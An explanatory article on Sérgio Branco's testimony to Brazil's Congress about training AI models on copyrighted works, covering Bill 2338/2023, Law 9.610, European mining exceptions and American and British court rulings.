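# Sérgio Branco on using copyrighted works to train AI models under Brazilian law

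## Who is Sérgio Branco, and what is Brazil's dispute over AI training about?

Sérgio Branco is a Brazilian copyright scholar and lawyer who co-founded the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), an independent non-profit. In 2025 and 2026 he testified in Brazil's Congress on whether a company may train an AI model on books, songs, photographs and news articles without permission from the rights holders. Brazil has no specific rule on this.

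Brazil's copyright statute, Law 9.610 (the LDA), dates from 1998. Congress is trying to write a rule on training into Bill 2338/2023, a general law on AI. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 with a section that generally requires payment for training. That section has met strong opposition since the bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. Branco is among its critics, though one of his complaints is that the money may never reach authors.

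### Branco's career and earlier writing

Branco earned a master's degree and a doctorate in civil law at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, then took postgraduate courses in intellectual property and in documentary film. He teaches at Ibmec, a private college, and is a guest researcher at the University of Montreal's public law research centre. From 2023 to 2025 he also taught and did research at Sciences Po in Paris. Branco (2025) gave this biography in *Direitos Autorais e Inteligência Artificial Generativa*, which he presented to the deputies who heard him on 10 September 2025.

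Branco's interest in how technology affects copyright long predates generative AI. He began *Direitos Autorais*, a chapter for a law course at the Fundação Getúlio Vargas published under his full surname, Branco Junior, with the act of copying. Until the middle of the twentieth century, he wrote, an unauthorised copy was always worse than the original, and not everyone had the means to make one. In *Copyright on the Internet and the use of Third Party Works*, a book in Portuguese that covers blogs, social media and file-sharing networks, he argued that people now create together far more than copyright theory allows for, and that the theory needs rethinking. Introducing the book, ITS Rio says more sharply that authors' rights have turned into the rights of producers, distributors and sellers, who collect in the author's name.

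In his later testimony, Branco repeatedly distinguished the person who creates a work from the company that collects payment for it. Brazilian law separates the author, who made the work, from the rights holder (*titular*), who owns the economic rights and is often a company. One of his 2025 slides showed the bill's article on payment, which provides for paying rights holders, with a reminder that "author" and "rights holder" are not synonyms.

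At that hearing, he also described copyright as a nineteenth-century system that lawmakers consolidated in the twentieth around restricted access, according to the transcript, Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025). When Napster and music downloads strained that system 25 years earlier, many people wanted to change the law, and some proposed making downloaders criminals. He said a new business model, streaming services such as Spotify and Netflix, proved more workable. He did not call this the only answer, but he concluded that copyright alone cannot resolve the AI problem and that legislators have to consider how their choices affect the market.

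### What training does with a work

To train a model, a developer first downloads web pages or obtains ready-made collections of books, images or recordings. Engineers then copy the material again to clean it, for instance by removing menus and duplicates, and store the result as a dataset. During training, a language model processes a passage piece by piece and predicts what comes next. A program compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right answer more likely. After a very large number of these corrections, the parameters hold statistical patterns of the language, and the developer can release the model without the dataset. The model does not contain most of the works in readable form, although models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

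Copyright law gives the owner of a work exclusive rights, above all the right to reproduce it, but allows some uses without permission, known as limitations and exceptions. Article 29 of Law 9.610 sets out the exclusive rights, and articles 46 to 48 set out the exceptions. An AI developer who copies a work therefore needs either a licence or an exception.

Witnesses in the Chamber disagreed about whether training reproduces works or only extracts data from them. Branco took no side. He called this a technical point that needs more debate, and a fundamental one, because it decides whether copyright is the right law to discuss. Of the steps described above, the extraction argument fits adjusting parameters much better than it fits collecting and cleaning, which leave ordinary digital copies on a disk. In *Audiência Pública*, Schirru assumes that the process involves multiple reproductions and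 asks whether every one of them should require permission or payment.

Luca Schirru, a copyright specialist at the federal institute for scientific information (Ibict), also stresses that text and data mining (TDM) differs from generative AI, which the public debate tends to overlook. TDM is the automated analysis of large bodies of text or data to find patterns. It is a step in training AI models, but researchers and journalists have also used it for their own purposes, and still do. In Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026), the transcript of a hearing on 3 August 2026, he gives the example of the fact-checking project Aos Fatos, which scans social networks and public sources for expressions that often accompany false news. Such work produces a correlation or a finding, which would not replace a novel in the market. The output of a commercial image or text generator can replace the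 works used to train it because it is the same kind of thing.

Many projects fall between these poles. Ibict is starting one, Savits, which would use AI, including generative AI, to help evaluate public policies. The institute may need to train it on patents, policy documents and academic articles, and copyright often protects the articles.

Branco distinguishes text and data mining from AI training less firmly than Schirru does. In 2025 he warned that training would move out of Brazil without greater freedom to mine. So he evidently takes freedom to mine to include a good deal of freedom to train, and his proposals should be read that way.

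### Bill 2338 from 2022 to 2026

On 17 February 2022 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, set up a commission of jurists to prepare a text on AI. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the lawyer Laura Schertel drafted its report. Pacheco introduced Bill 2338 in May 2023. A temporary Senate committee under Carlos Viana then worked on the bill and considered 197 amendments. Eduardo Gomes was its rapporteur, the member who writes the committee's report and the text it votes on.

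It approved Gomes's text on 5 December 2024. According to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill's passage, the full Senate voted on 10 December. The record lists only four senators against. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

The Chamber sent Bill 2338 to a special committee on 29 April 2025, chaired by Luísa Canziani with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) set out public hearings until September, then a report, debate and a committee vote. The hearings went roughly to plan, with Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counting twelve between 20 May and 30 September, but the report did not follow. In December 2025 the federal government introduced its own bill on the national system for governing AI. Marques Junior (2025) pointed out in *Indicação nº 121/2025* that this bill alters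 parts of Bill 2338.

Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, said he would work for a committee vote by 9 June 2026 and a vote of the full house soon after, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing, as O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) reported. He also wanted an understanding with the Senate first, which makes sense because a text that the Chamber amends goes back there.

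On 8 July, Gandelman (2026) told the Brazilian Bar Institute in *Indicação 76/2026* that deputies were discussing whether to delete all or part of the bill's copyright section. On 3 August Patrícia Blanco, who chairs the Social Communication Council, an advisory body of Congress, opened its hearing on the bill by saying that the council was still waiting anxiously for Ribeiro's report. Branco was her first speaker that morning.

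### What the Senate text provides

The copyright section runs from article 62 to article 66. The dispute over training concerns articles 62 to 65, which Gandelman reproduces in full. Article 66 deals with people's image and voice.

**Article 62** requires developers who use protected content to publish a summary of what they used on an easily accessible website. The duty covers mining, training, retraining, testing, validation and application, and is subject to trade and industrial secrecy. The details are left to later regulation, so the text leaves unclear whether a photographer could learn from a summary that a dataset contains her pictures.

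**Article 63**, the exception, allows automated use of protected content in text and data mining, free of charge, "for the purposes of research and development of AI systems". It covers scientific, research and educational organisations, museums, public archives and libraries. They must have lawful access to the works, gained without piracy or breaking a technical barrier, and may not pursue commercial ends. They may use only as much as the purpose requires, without harming rights holders' economic interests or competing with the normal exploitation of the works. They must store copies securely and only for as long as they need them, and may not display or circulate the works.

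The article's exception excludes institutions that a for-profit AI supplier controls, is affiliated with, or has shareholding ties with. This prevents a company that sells AI systems from mining data through a research institute linked to it in these ways. Another paragraph extends the exception to any public or private body that mines data for AI systems that combat copyright infringement.

The bill that the Senate approved does not include journalists among those who may mine works freely, although The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* says it does. The confusion probably comes from an earlier draft. Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais* described a report by Gomes that listed journalism alongside research institutions and museums. Schirru told the council in August 2026 that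 the word had since been removed and asked for it to be restored. Even if it were restored, a newspaper funded by subscriptions and advertising might not qualify, because the ban on commercial purposes would still apply.

The stated purpose, "research and development of AI systems", is also ambiguous. It may mean research of any kind plus the development of AI, or only research and development that concerns AI. On the narrower reading, article 63 does not clearly protect a historian who mines digitised newspapers without intending to build a model. Schirru thinks a good deal is at stake for research. His slides quote a 2021 study in which Handke, Guibault and Vallbé found that data mining makes up a smaller share of research in countries where academics need rights holders' express consent. He warned the council against inferring direct causation from the wider claim that open copyright laws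 go with high innovation rankings.

Article 64 lets rights holders opt out by prohibiting the use of their content in developing AI systems, except in the cases covered by article 63. A prohibition made after training does not free the company from liability for damages. The article does not specify what form the prohibition must take or where a developer should look for it.

**Article 65** requires an "AI agent" that uses protected content in mining, training or development to pay the rights holders. They may negotiate directly or through collective management, in which an association licenses works and collects payments for many owners, or they may choose to charge nothing. The price has to be reasonable and proportionate, and it should take account of the AI company's size and how far its outputs compete with the originals. The article has no exemption based on size, which Schirru finds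 odd because other parts of the bill treat start-ups and open models more leniently.

Payment under article 65 is due only to rights holders domiciled in Brazil or in a country that gives Brazilians equivalent protection. On that wording, a novelist in a country without a comparable duty to pay could claim nothing.

The relation between articles 63 and 65 is open to interpretation because article 65 covers mining in general and does not expressly exempt libraries or universities. Branco reads article 63 as the exception and article 65 as the rule. Article 63 describes free uses, but he thinks it is so restrictive that payment will be the norm.

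### The quarrel over payment

The Rio Times reports that software companies, through their association ABES, and agribusiness groups want Congress to adopt the European opt-out model or drop the copyright provisions. They argue that developers will otherwise train models abroad, where it costs less and the law is clearer, and sell the finished product in Brazil. Training abroad would conflict with the government's plans, which assign R$23 billion to computing infrastructure and Portuguese-language models.

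Musicians led by the singer Marisa Monte defend the duty to pay, as do journalists. Antônio Paulo da Silva Santos of the National Federation of Journalists told deputies in September 2025 that the profession had lost 10,982 formal jobs between 2013 and 2023, or 18 per cent of the total, and asked for mandatory payment whenever developers train on journalists' work. Most of that decline came before generative AI was in wide use, so it reflects the profession's existing weakness more than the effects of AI. Carla Egydio, who spoke for an association of 155 digital news outlets, said that if Congress leaves copyright out of the law, judges will decide the matter case by case, as they already do in other countries.

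Branco agrees with the companies that a costly regime may push training abroad, and with the creators that AI output can take work away from the people whose works helped train the models. He wants freer mining, with payment where rights holders opt out or where access requires a licence. By 2026, others shared some of his worries. *Impactos na comunicação social da IA Gen*, a set of slides that defends the Senate text, lists among the relevant concerns from the Chamber's hearings that payment would not reach individual creators and that mining abroad would give rights holders no claim to payment.

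## Is training AI on protected works lawful in Brazil today?

Training AI on protected works is probably unlawful if the developer makes the copies in Brazil and has no licence, though Brazilian courts have hardly tested the point. In his latest statement, on 3 August 2026, Branco told the Social Communication Council that present law contains "nenhuma autorização" (no authorisation at all) for training AI on works without permission, according to the Senado Federal's transcript.

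Article 29 of Law 9.610 requires the author's prior and express permission for any use of a work, and Branco finds nothing in the law's chapter on limitations that would let a developer train a model without that permission.

He said this while answering Caio Loures, a council member, who had asked whether a right to payment that authors cannot sign away would work in film and television. Branco thought it would help with existing works. In his view, the contract rules in current law support the idea, because a right over training is new and a new right belongs to the person who created the work. He cited no article, but his point fits article 49, which limits a transfer of rights to kinds of use that existed when the parties signed. On that reading, a novelist who sold all her rights to a publisher in 1999 might still hold the right to license training. But Branco added that authors have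 already signed their rights away and that companies now negotiate over the archives. A developer who wants to obey article 29 may therefore not know whom to ask for permission.

### Does training use the work?

Branco had sounded less sure eleven months earlier, when he told deputies that the choice between reproduction and data extraction needed more debate. At the end of that hearing, Victor Drummond, who runs the actors' association Interartis, pointed to the last item of article 29, which extends the author's control to any other kind of use, existing or yet to be invented. Drummond concluded that the law already covers training, whatever it is called. Branco was not persuaded. According to the Chamber's transcript, he said that a developer may be using the work or only data taken from it, and that he did not know the technical answer.

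Branco's reply is sound, because a rule about every use of a work cannot determine whether something is a use. It also makes his two statements consistent if he means that no exception covers training if training uses works. But in 2026 he did not state that condition, and he described training as a right that belongs to the author. He may have decided between the two statements that training is a use, though he did not say so.

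Even if his doubt about training is justified, collecting and cleaning the material still falls under article 29. That article requires permission to include a work in a database or store it in a computer, and Senado Federal's *Lei de direitos autorais* (1998) defines reproduction to include any electronic storage, permanent or temporary. Article 30 exempts some temporary copies, but only those made in the course of a use that the owner has authorised.

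That leaves open the legal status of adjusting the parameters and of the finished model. These questions matter most when a company copies works and trains a model abroad, then offers it in Brazil, because only the parameters enter the country.

Allan Rocha de Souza, the president of the copyright research institute IBDAutoral, has argued that mining only extracts information. Copyright protects the form an author gives a work and leaves facts and ideas free. Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei 9610* (1998) applies the same principle to databases, whose protection does not extend to the data in them. In a 2022 article for Congresso em Foco, Rocha de Souza gave the example of a Van Gogh painting. Its dimensions, its colours and the contrast between them are information about the painting, and a researcher who extracts them does not exploit the painting itself.

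The example suits a statistical study of art better than it suits a language model, which learns from the order of authors' words. That order is much closer to what copyright protects, even if most of what the model retains is common to many texts.

Rocha de Souza wrote that anyone who mines texts and data in Brazil is, to say the least, at the limit of legality. His institute, IBDAutoral, conceded more in its submission to the Senate's commission of jurists, *Inteligência Artificial, Direitos Autorais e Mineração de Textos e Dados* (2022). It accepted that article 29 gives owners control over several acts that mining involves: copying the material, adapting it for machines to read and placing it in a database. The extraction argument therefore works better as a reason for Congress to create an exception than as a defence in court.

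### The ministry's seven violations

The Culture Ministry is certain that unlicensed training is illegal. In September 2025, the Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais' *Direitos de autor e direitos conexos no PL 2338/2023* (2025) counted at least six violations of Law 9.610 for each work used. In his slides for the council, *Impactos na Comunicação Social do PL 2338/2023* (2026), the ministry's copyright secretary, Marcos Alves de Souza, raised the count to at least seven breached provisions for every work and every use, including the stage at which a chatbot generates its answers.

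He went through the list aloud:

- Mining reproduces the work.
- Tokenising, which cuts a text into short pieces and turns them into numbers, reproduces it again.
- The developer includes the work in a database.
- The developer breaks technical protection measures.
- The developer breaks the rights-management information attached to the work.
- The developer makes something derived from the work.
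- Training infringes the author's moral rights, because it separates the work from the author's name and may damage its integrity.

The first and third items rest on the wording of article 29 and are hard to dispute. The fourth depends on whether developers broke protections. Marcos de Souza reasons that they must have, because they scraped the whole internet, but many web pages have no protections, and Branco limits his own argument to works that anyone can lawfully access. The sixth assumes an answer to a question Branco left open, which is whether a model built from a work's data uses the work. These doubts don't weaken the ministry's conclusion much, because one unlicensed reproduction is enough to make the training unlawful unless an exception applies.

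### Is the list of exceptions closed?

Article 46 allows a person to copy small excerpts for private use without seeking profit, and to quote passages for study or criticism. It also allows small excerpts in a new work if reproducing them is not the new work's main purpose and does not harm the normal exploitation of the original. Article 47 allows paraphrase and parody, and article 48 lets people depict works that stand permanently in public places. None of these exceptions covers copying thousands of whole books. IBDAutoral cites a 2022 study by Flynn, Schirru, Palmedo and Izquierdo that puts Brazil among the few countries where researchers may reproduce only quotations and short passages.

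However, the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), which has the last word on federal statutes, does not treat the list as complete. In REsp 964.404, decided in 2011, it held that the organisers of a free, non-profit religious event in a school did not have to pay ECAD, the office that collects payment for public performances of music, for music at the event. According to the headnote, reproduced in Superior Tribunal de Justiça's *Recurso Especial nº 1.371.835* (2013), judges must read article 46 in the light of constitutional rights that may conflict with the author's, including privacy, culture, education and religion. The limitations in articles 46 to 48 are examples, and others may follow from the same principles.

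Fairbanks and Souza point out in *Precedentes Judiciais e o Paradigma das Limitações aos Direitos Autorais* that the panel was unanimous. IBDAutoral says that Enunciado 115, a statement adopted at a 2019 commercial law conference, consolidated this reading among judges. Such statements guide courts but do not bind them.

Branco's sentence therefore matches the text of the statute but is an incomplete account of Brazilian law. At the two hearings, he did not mention these rulings or say whether he considers the list closed. The slides he showed in 2025 quote article 29 but nothing from articles 46 to 48. His conclusion is compatible with a closed list, but also with an open list that does not cover training.

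The STJ has applied its 2011 ruling narrowly. In the 2013 decision, the Diocese of Jaboticabal asked the court to declare that it needed no permission, and owed nothing, for music at any free religious event it might hold. Justice Paulo de Tarso Sanseverino, who had also written the 2011 ruling, refused. He held that exempting every event would interfere with commercial exploitation and harm authors' legitimate interests, whereas the 2011 case had concerned one exceptional occasion. He also noted that Law 9.610 had removed the earlier requirement that a performance aim at profit before payment is due. So an AI developer cannot rely on non-profit status alone.

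Other disputes over copyright limitations have since reached the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ). *Recurso Especial nº 1.575.225* (2016) concerns music at a school's June festival. In *REsp 1.503.038*, the municipality of Igrejinha argued that its free public events needed no permission. These cases too are about playing songs in public, which is very different from copying whole libraries to build a product.

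### Could commercial training pass the three-step test?

The STJ decides whether an unlisted use is free with a test from the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. The use must be a special case, must not conflict with the normal commercial exploitation of the work, and must not unjustifiably harm the author's legitimate interests.

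A company that trains a commercial generator on everything it can find would have trouble from the start, because it would be asking for freedom to use every kind of work in any number of products. That looks more like the diocese's request than like one afternoon of music in a school, even though the company could argue that training is a specific, well-defined purpose.

IBDAutoral argued in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT, that mining does not harm the normal exploitation of a work because it uses the information internally and does not reproduce the work in the final product. There is now a market in training licences, and O Estado de S. Paulo, one of Brazil's main newspapers, has sold one to OpenAI. Unlicensed training deprives owners of such sales. Developers can fairly answer that this argument is circular, because owners can sell these licences only if the law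 requires developers to buy them.

The prejudice to authors is harder to dismiss, since a generator's output may compete with the works it was trained on. But the test concerns the works that the developer copied, so part of the harm that worries Branco falls outside it. He told the council that AI will replace commissions for new works. If a company generates a jingle instead of hiring a composer, she loses income, but her existing songs may sell as well as before.

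In its 2025 slides, the ministry concludes that text and data mining fails two of the three steps, but it doesn't specify which. That seems about right for large commercial generators but too sweeping for mining in general. A public university that mines medical articles can appeal to education and science, and its findings do not compete with the articles. But the university would learn whether it had passed the test only after someone sued. Even IBDAutoral, which favours the open reading, says that current law doesn't give mining projects enough legal certainty.

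### Folha de S.Paulo v. OpenAI

The newspaper Folha de S.Paulo brought a case that might have answered this question. In September 2025, João Brant, the presidency's secretary for digital policies, told deputies that Folha had been seeking an agreement with OpenAI until the company stopped answering its emails. Meanwhile, he said, OpenAI kept crawling the site 45,000 times a month despite the paywall.

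According to Marcos de Souza, the case had ended in a negotiated settlement by August 2026. He told the council that the settlement was a kind of confession, because a company would not have settled if it believed it had broken no rule or was safe because it had mined data outside Brazil. That conclusion does not follow, since a company may settle to save costs, to avoid an unfavourable precedent or to obtain a newspaper's archive on good terms. The settlement did not resolve whether training is lawful.

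Marcos de Souza also recalled that when Folha announced the suit, his staff asked ChatGPT about it and received a complete copy of the paper's report. The report had only just appeared, so the model is very unlikely to have learned it in training. ChatGPT more likely found it through a live web search, which Diogo Cortiz, an AI researcher at the Catholic University of São Paulo, had described to deputies as a separate stage from training. The copy may well infringe Folha's rights, but it is weak evidence about how OpenAI trained the model.

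Carla Egydio told the council at the same hearing that Brazil still had too few decisions to show how Law 9.610 applies to AI. Marcos de Souza said lawsuits were only beginning. He blamed the difficulty of access to the courts and added that many people were waiting to see what happened to Bill 2338.

If the ministry is right about present law, authors can already refuse permission in advance, and rights holders who wait for the bill may lose that power. No article of the bill shown in the ministry's 2025 slides preserves it. The bill instead offers them an opt-out and payment. Drummond, who supports the bill, told deputies that it suits the owners of AI tools better than current law, under which lawyers could bring millions of suits.

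Even if a court accepted the extraction argument, developers might still be liable. In 2025 Branco said that the problem also involves unfair competition and parasitic use, above all in journalism, where a system can take the facts a reporter has gathered without copying her wording.

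## What does Branco take from European and American law?

Branco's main point about foreign law is that developers in the European Union and the United States can train on many lawfully accessible works without paying. He concludes that if Brazil requires payment for training, developers may do it elsewhere. Under his own formula, mining is free unless a copyright owner opts out, in which case the developer pays. This resembles the European rule, although at the 2026 hearing he attributed the opt-out to the Brazilian bill.

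### Europe's two mining exceptions

Branco told the Social Communication Council that a 2019 EU directive allows text and data mining in certain cases (Senado Federal, 2026). The directive, 2019/790, contains two exceptions for mining.

**Article 3** covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities, libraries and museums. They may copy works they can lawfully access and mine them for scientific research. Rights holders cannot opt out, and a contract that forbids this mining has no effect. The institutions may keep the copies in secure storage so that others can verify their results.

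**Article 4** lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works and mine them for any purpose. The exception does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the use. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable, for instance in a site's metadata or terms of use. Some scholars doubt that legislators had generative AI in mind in 2019, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 treats article 4 as covering it. The act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

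The Brazilian Senate borrowed from both European articles in Bill 2338. Article 63 of the bill is a stricter version of the European article 3. Article 64 adopts the opt-out from article 4, but the bill leaves out the main part of that article, a general permission for companies to mine. If a novelist doesn't opt out, a company in Germany may mine her book for free, while a company in Brazil would owe her money under the Senate text. Branco's formula would bring Brazil close to the German result.

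German courts have begun to define the limits of these exceptions. In December 2025 the higher regional court in Hamburg rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, a non-profit that had copied his picture while compiling a dataset for AI training, because the mining exceptions covered the copying. A month earlier, a Munich court had ruled for GEMA, the German music collecting society, against OpenAI. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of well-known songs, and the court concluded that the model's parameters contained copies of them, which the mining exception did not cover. Marcos de Souza told the council that GEMA had also just won a case against the music generator Suno in Munich. A developer who relies on article 4 therefore still risks infringing copyright if the model memorises works.

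### Fair use and the Anthropic ruling

The United States has no specific exception for mining. Under section 107 of its Copyright Act, courts decide whether an unlicensed use is fair by weighing four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it gives the material a new purpose or meaning;
- the nature of the work, since a novel enjoys stronger protection than a factual text;
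- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
- the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, applied these factors in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors against the developer of the Claude models. He ruled that training on the books was fair because it was highly transformative, and that scanning printed books Anthropic had bought was also fair, but that downloading more than seven million books from pirate libraries and keeping them was not. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users copies of their books, which Alsup noted would have been a different case.

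Three months later Branco told deputies that the American court had allowed the training but not the use of pirated books, for which a developer has to pay. According to the transcript (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), he also said "não temos fair use" (we do not have fair use) in the same sentence. He almost certainly meant that Brazil does not have it, because he then said the court had permitted the training by an equivalent route. He concluded from the case that a developer needs a licence for works behind a paywall and for structured databases, since otherwise the law would permit piracy.

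Days before Branco spoke, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle the claims over the pirated books. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. This is misleading, because the payment was for piracy and Alsup had already found the training lawful. Few Brazilian authors are likely to have benefited, since the settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office.

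Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge of the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta* for Meta on much narrower grounds: the authors had offered no good evidence that Meta's model harmed the market for their books. Chhabria thought that a flood of machine-written books could cause such harm, and that this would make unlicensed training unlawful in many cases. His concern is close to what Branco calls substitutive use, where people use AI output instead of an original work or instead of hiring its creator.

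### Branco's prediction about the United States

In August 2026 Branco told the council that in several decisions American courts had leaned towards fair use because they regarded training as transformative. He added that the United States was unlikely, partly for geopolitical reasons, to reject fair use for mining lawfully accessible works. He did not explain those reasons, but he presumably meant competition with China.

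Eight weeks later, on 29 September, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected a fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. It was the first ruling by a US appeals court on AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross had trained a legal search engine on thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that editors write for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The search engine found existing court opinions and generated no new text. The court upheld a decision that had found the use not transformative because Ross took the headnotes to build a competing product.

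Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Madigan (2026), writing for a rights holders' group in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks it threatens generative AI companies. Mills reads it as ruling out fair use wherever a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging, which would cover most books and news. But Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that the court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", which suggests a narrower holding about copying a competitor. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges were wrong even on the preliminary question of whether copyright protects headnotes.

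Branco's prediction concerned works that anyone can lawfully read online, so *Ross* does not refute it. Westlaw charges for access, and Ross obtained the material through a contractor after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. The ruling shows, however, that a court may give more weight to competition than Branco's summary implied. His geopolitical argument is weaker as a forecast of what judges will do, because none of the four factors concerns national interest. It may well predict what Congress would do if developers began to lose. Marcos de Souza expects the *New York Times* suit against OpenAI to show which way the courts are heading. Until a higher court rules on generative AI, Branco's prediction is plausible but less certain than he made it sound.

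Developers can also train their models in other countries. *Inovação e tutela jurídica*, a Brazilian study of image generators, reports that Israel's justice ministry considers training on protected works to be fair use. Japan's cultural affairs agency distinguishes between developing a model and using it later, and in its view developers don't need permission for the first stage.

### The argument from the Berne Convention

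In 2025 Branco told the deputies that his argument about territory was perhaps the most important thing he had to share with them. The argument starts from article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, which Brazil adopted by decree in 1975. Under that article, apart from the convention's own provisions, the extent of protection and the means of enforcing it depend exclusively on the law of the country "where protection is claimed".

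Branco takes this to mean that a Brazilian author who objects to a use of her work abroad has to sue there, under that country's rules. For example, he said, a Brazilian book may enter the public domain earlier in another country than in Brazil. If a country lets developers train on lawfully accessible works for free, the author receives nothing for training done there. Developers have a reason to move their training to that country if Brazil charges a high price for it. One of Branco's slides listed the results as training in another territory, no copyright payments, and no development of competitive national models. By 2026 he was saying that Brazil might export the training and import only the finished models.

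Branco's reading of article 5(2) merges two questions: which country's law applies, and which country's courts may hear the case. The article covers only the first. Most scholars take "the country where protection is claimed" to mean the country for whose territory the author seeks protection, usually where the copying took place. The article doesn't require the author to sue there. Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure lets Brazilian courts hear claims against a foreign company that has a branch in Brazil, so a novelist could try to sue in São Paulo over copying in California. The judge would probably still apply American law to the copying. The novelist would avoid a foreign lawsuit but might well lose anyway, so this correction weakens Branco's conclusion only slightly.

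Article 5(2) does not, however, exempt a company from Brazilian law for what it does in Brazil. If a chatbot trained in California gives a reader in Recife a chapter of the novel, Law 9.610 applies to that use. Developers in Europe are also less free to train on Brazilian works than Branco's argument suggests. A Brazilian novelist who puts a machine-readable reservation on her website can invoke it against a developer in Germany, because article 4 of the directive applies regardless of where she lives.

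### Getty Images v. Stability AI

The gap that Branco describes determined much of the outcome of a British case. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, alleging that it had trained the model on millions of Getty's pictures. Getty dropped the training claim during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom.

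Getty still argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the finished model available there. Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument in the High Court in November 2025. She accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could count as an infringing copy, but found that Stability's model did not store Getty's photographs. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim over images that showed its watermark. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal the infringing copy ruling.

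The case supports Branco on payment. Stability was based in Britain and offered its model there, yet the training claim failed because Getty could not show that the copying happened in Britain. But his argument assumes that losing the payments and losing the national industry come together, and Stability kept its headquarters in London. A Brazilian start-up could likewise rent servers abroad and keep its engineers in São Paulo. Brazil would then lose the payments and some investment in data centres, but it could still have a competitive company.

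The outcome also depended on Smith's view of what a model contains. A week later, the Munich court found copies of song lyrics in the parameters of OpenAI's models. A Brazilian judge who agreed with the Munich court could treat releasing a foreign model in Brazil as a use of the works inside it, wherever it was trained. That would help a songwriter whose lyrics the model had memorised, but not most authors, whose works leave only statistical traces.

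### Do copyright rules move training?

Branco presented the move abroad as a likely consequence but cited no study of where companies train their models or why. The closest evidence is the research Schirru cited on consent and academic data mining. That research measures what scholars study, so it cannot show where companies run their computers.

Brazil already sends much of its computing abroad. Ribeiro, the rapporteur, told the 2025 hearing he believed the share of data processing done in Brazil was lower than the 30 per cent an earlier witness had given. He blamed a lack of infrastructure, which would send training abroad even if Brazil charged nothing for it. He still took up Branco's warning and asked the witnesses how Brazil could charge for training without driving all of it abroad.

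American experience also suggests that copyright matters less than computing power, capital and skilled staff. Companies in the United States trained the leading models for years before any court had ruled on whether generative training was fair use. But a small Brazilian company that rents computing power can choose a foreign data centre from a menu, so even a modest payment for using copyrighted works might lead it to train abroad. Branco's mechanism is therefore most plausible for small Brazilian companies, which are the ones he most wants to keep in the country.

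His own reading of Brazilian law complicates the argument that the bill would push training abroad. If Law 9.610 does not authorise training, a developer in São Paulo already legally needs permission from every copyright owner, which is harder to get than a licence under the Senate text. The bill can push training abroad only because hardly anyone enforces the present law, while collecting societies would have good reason to enforce a new duty to pay.

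### Brant's reply and the government's proposal

João Brant, from the presidency, answered Branco at the end of the 2025 hearing. He said that training abroad would be possible under any model Brazil chooses, even if an opt-out replaced payment. He saw a role for the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for copyright and patents, and thought Brazil might lead the way with a more protective system.

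Branco began his closing remarks by conceding the point, saying "João, você tem toda a razão" (João, you are quite right). He added that Brazil still needs a model that encourages innovation, which seemed to him to require flexibility in training, and that the difficulty was to avoid creating an even bigger problem.

Branco conceded more than he needed to. Brant is right that a developer can escape an opt-out by leaving Brazil, but the incentive to leave depends on how much stricter Brazil is than the alternatives. If Brazil adopted a rule like article 4, a developer would gain nothing by moving to Germany, and would gain by moving to the United States only for works whose owners had opted out. If Brazil imposed a general duty to pay, the developer would save money on nearly every work by moving to either country. Branco came close to this answer in 2026, when he told the council that the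 danger was Brazilian rules being out of line with those elsewhere.

By then the government had a different solution. Its proposal to Ribeiro, set out in *Impactos na Comunicação Social do PL 2338/2023*, requires payment if a system is on the Brazilian market, even if the mining, training, development and data processing all took place abroad. Marcos de Souza told the council that he meant this rule to address the effect Branco had described. He pointed out that many laws, such as those on data protection, now apply beyond national borders.

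Branco had expressed doubt about rules of this kind earlier that morning. He said that applying Brazilian law to training abroad "could be a problem" under international law, but did not name the rule it might break. He then set the legal question aside and argued that even if everyone had to pay, large companies could afford licences while start-ups and non-profits perhaps could not. Caio Loures later asked him whether the government's changes, including the market criterion, solved the problem. Branco's answer did not address the law's territorial reach.

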